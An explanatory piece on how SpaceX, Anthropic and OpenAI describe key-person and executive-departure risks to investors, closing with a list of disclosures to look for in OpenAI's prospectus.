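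SpaceX warns investors that losing Elon Musk could significantly disrupt its management. It calls him the "driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success" in a passage quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Question About Elon Musk That SpaceX Refuses to Answer* (2026). Moneywise quotes the company's admission that he "does not devote his full time and attention" to SpaceX. He also runs Tesla, and Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) lists Neuralink and the Boring Company among his other distractions.

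SpaceX's lack of key-person life insurance on Musk, which especially alarmed 24/7 Wall St., seems a poor reason to worry. Even a $1 billion policy would cover less than 0.1% of the combined $1.25 trillion valuation of SpaceX and xAI in their February merger. Such insurance makes more sense for the small, fast-growing companies that Israelsen and Yonker studied.

Anthropic spreads the risk over more people. In passages quoted by Gerut, the company describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but singles out the Amodeis as "critical to setting our strategic direction" and "difficult to replace". Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if enough founders left, a trust set up to protect Anthropic's mission would take control of the company. Investors therefore have to consider what the trustees would do, as well as who would manage the business.

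OpenAI could warn investors about the possible loss of Altman, of Altman and Brockman, or of "senior management" in general. The general warning would be the least informative. Because Brockman now runs so much of the business, a useful warning would name him and identify who could take over his work.

The tense of a warning also matters. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a US appeals court held that a warning can mislead investors if it describes a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. A heading in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus of June 1, begins "We have experienced, and will likely continue to experience, launch delays and failures", which makes clear that the problem is real. OpenAI would be safer, and more informative, if it wrote that it had lost several senior executives in 2026, rather than only that it might lose some.

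### What to look for in OpenAI's prospectus

The following facts would help settle the dispute over the August exits. The rules don't guarantee that OpenAI will disclose all of them.

- Any severance OpenAI paid Dresser, and the terms of her contract.
- The number of shares each departing executive forfeited or kept. If OpenAI let Dresser's shares go on vesting after she left, she gave up less than McCormick assumed. The same question applies to Simo, who stayed on as an adviser.
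- Purchases of shares from Lightcap or other executives in the August tender offer.
- Retention grants made after August, especially to Brockman, Friar and Rajic. Anthropic gave each of the Amodeis share grants in 2026 that pay out over several years only if they stay. Similar grants at OpenAI would make further exits less likely, but a sudden, very large one could mean that the board feared losing someone.
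- Differences between the officers in the June draft and those in the final version, including anyone who left after August.
- A succession plan for Altman and Brockman. No rule requires a detailed one, so a specific plan would be more reassuring than a sentence saying that the board reviews the subject.
- Revenue from business customers for each quarter since the middle of 2026, along with any figures on renewals. These would be the best test of Dujmovic's concern that turnover in the sales team would hurt the company's results.
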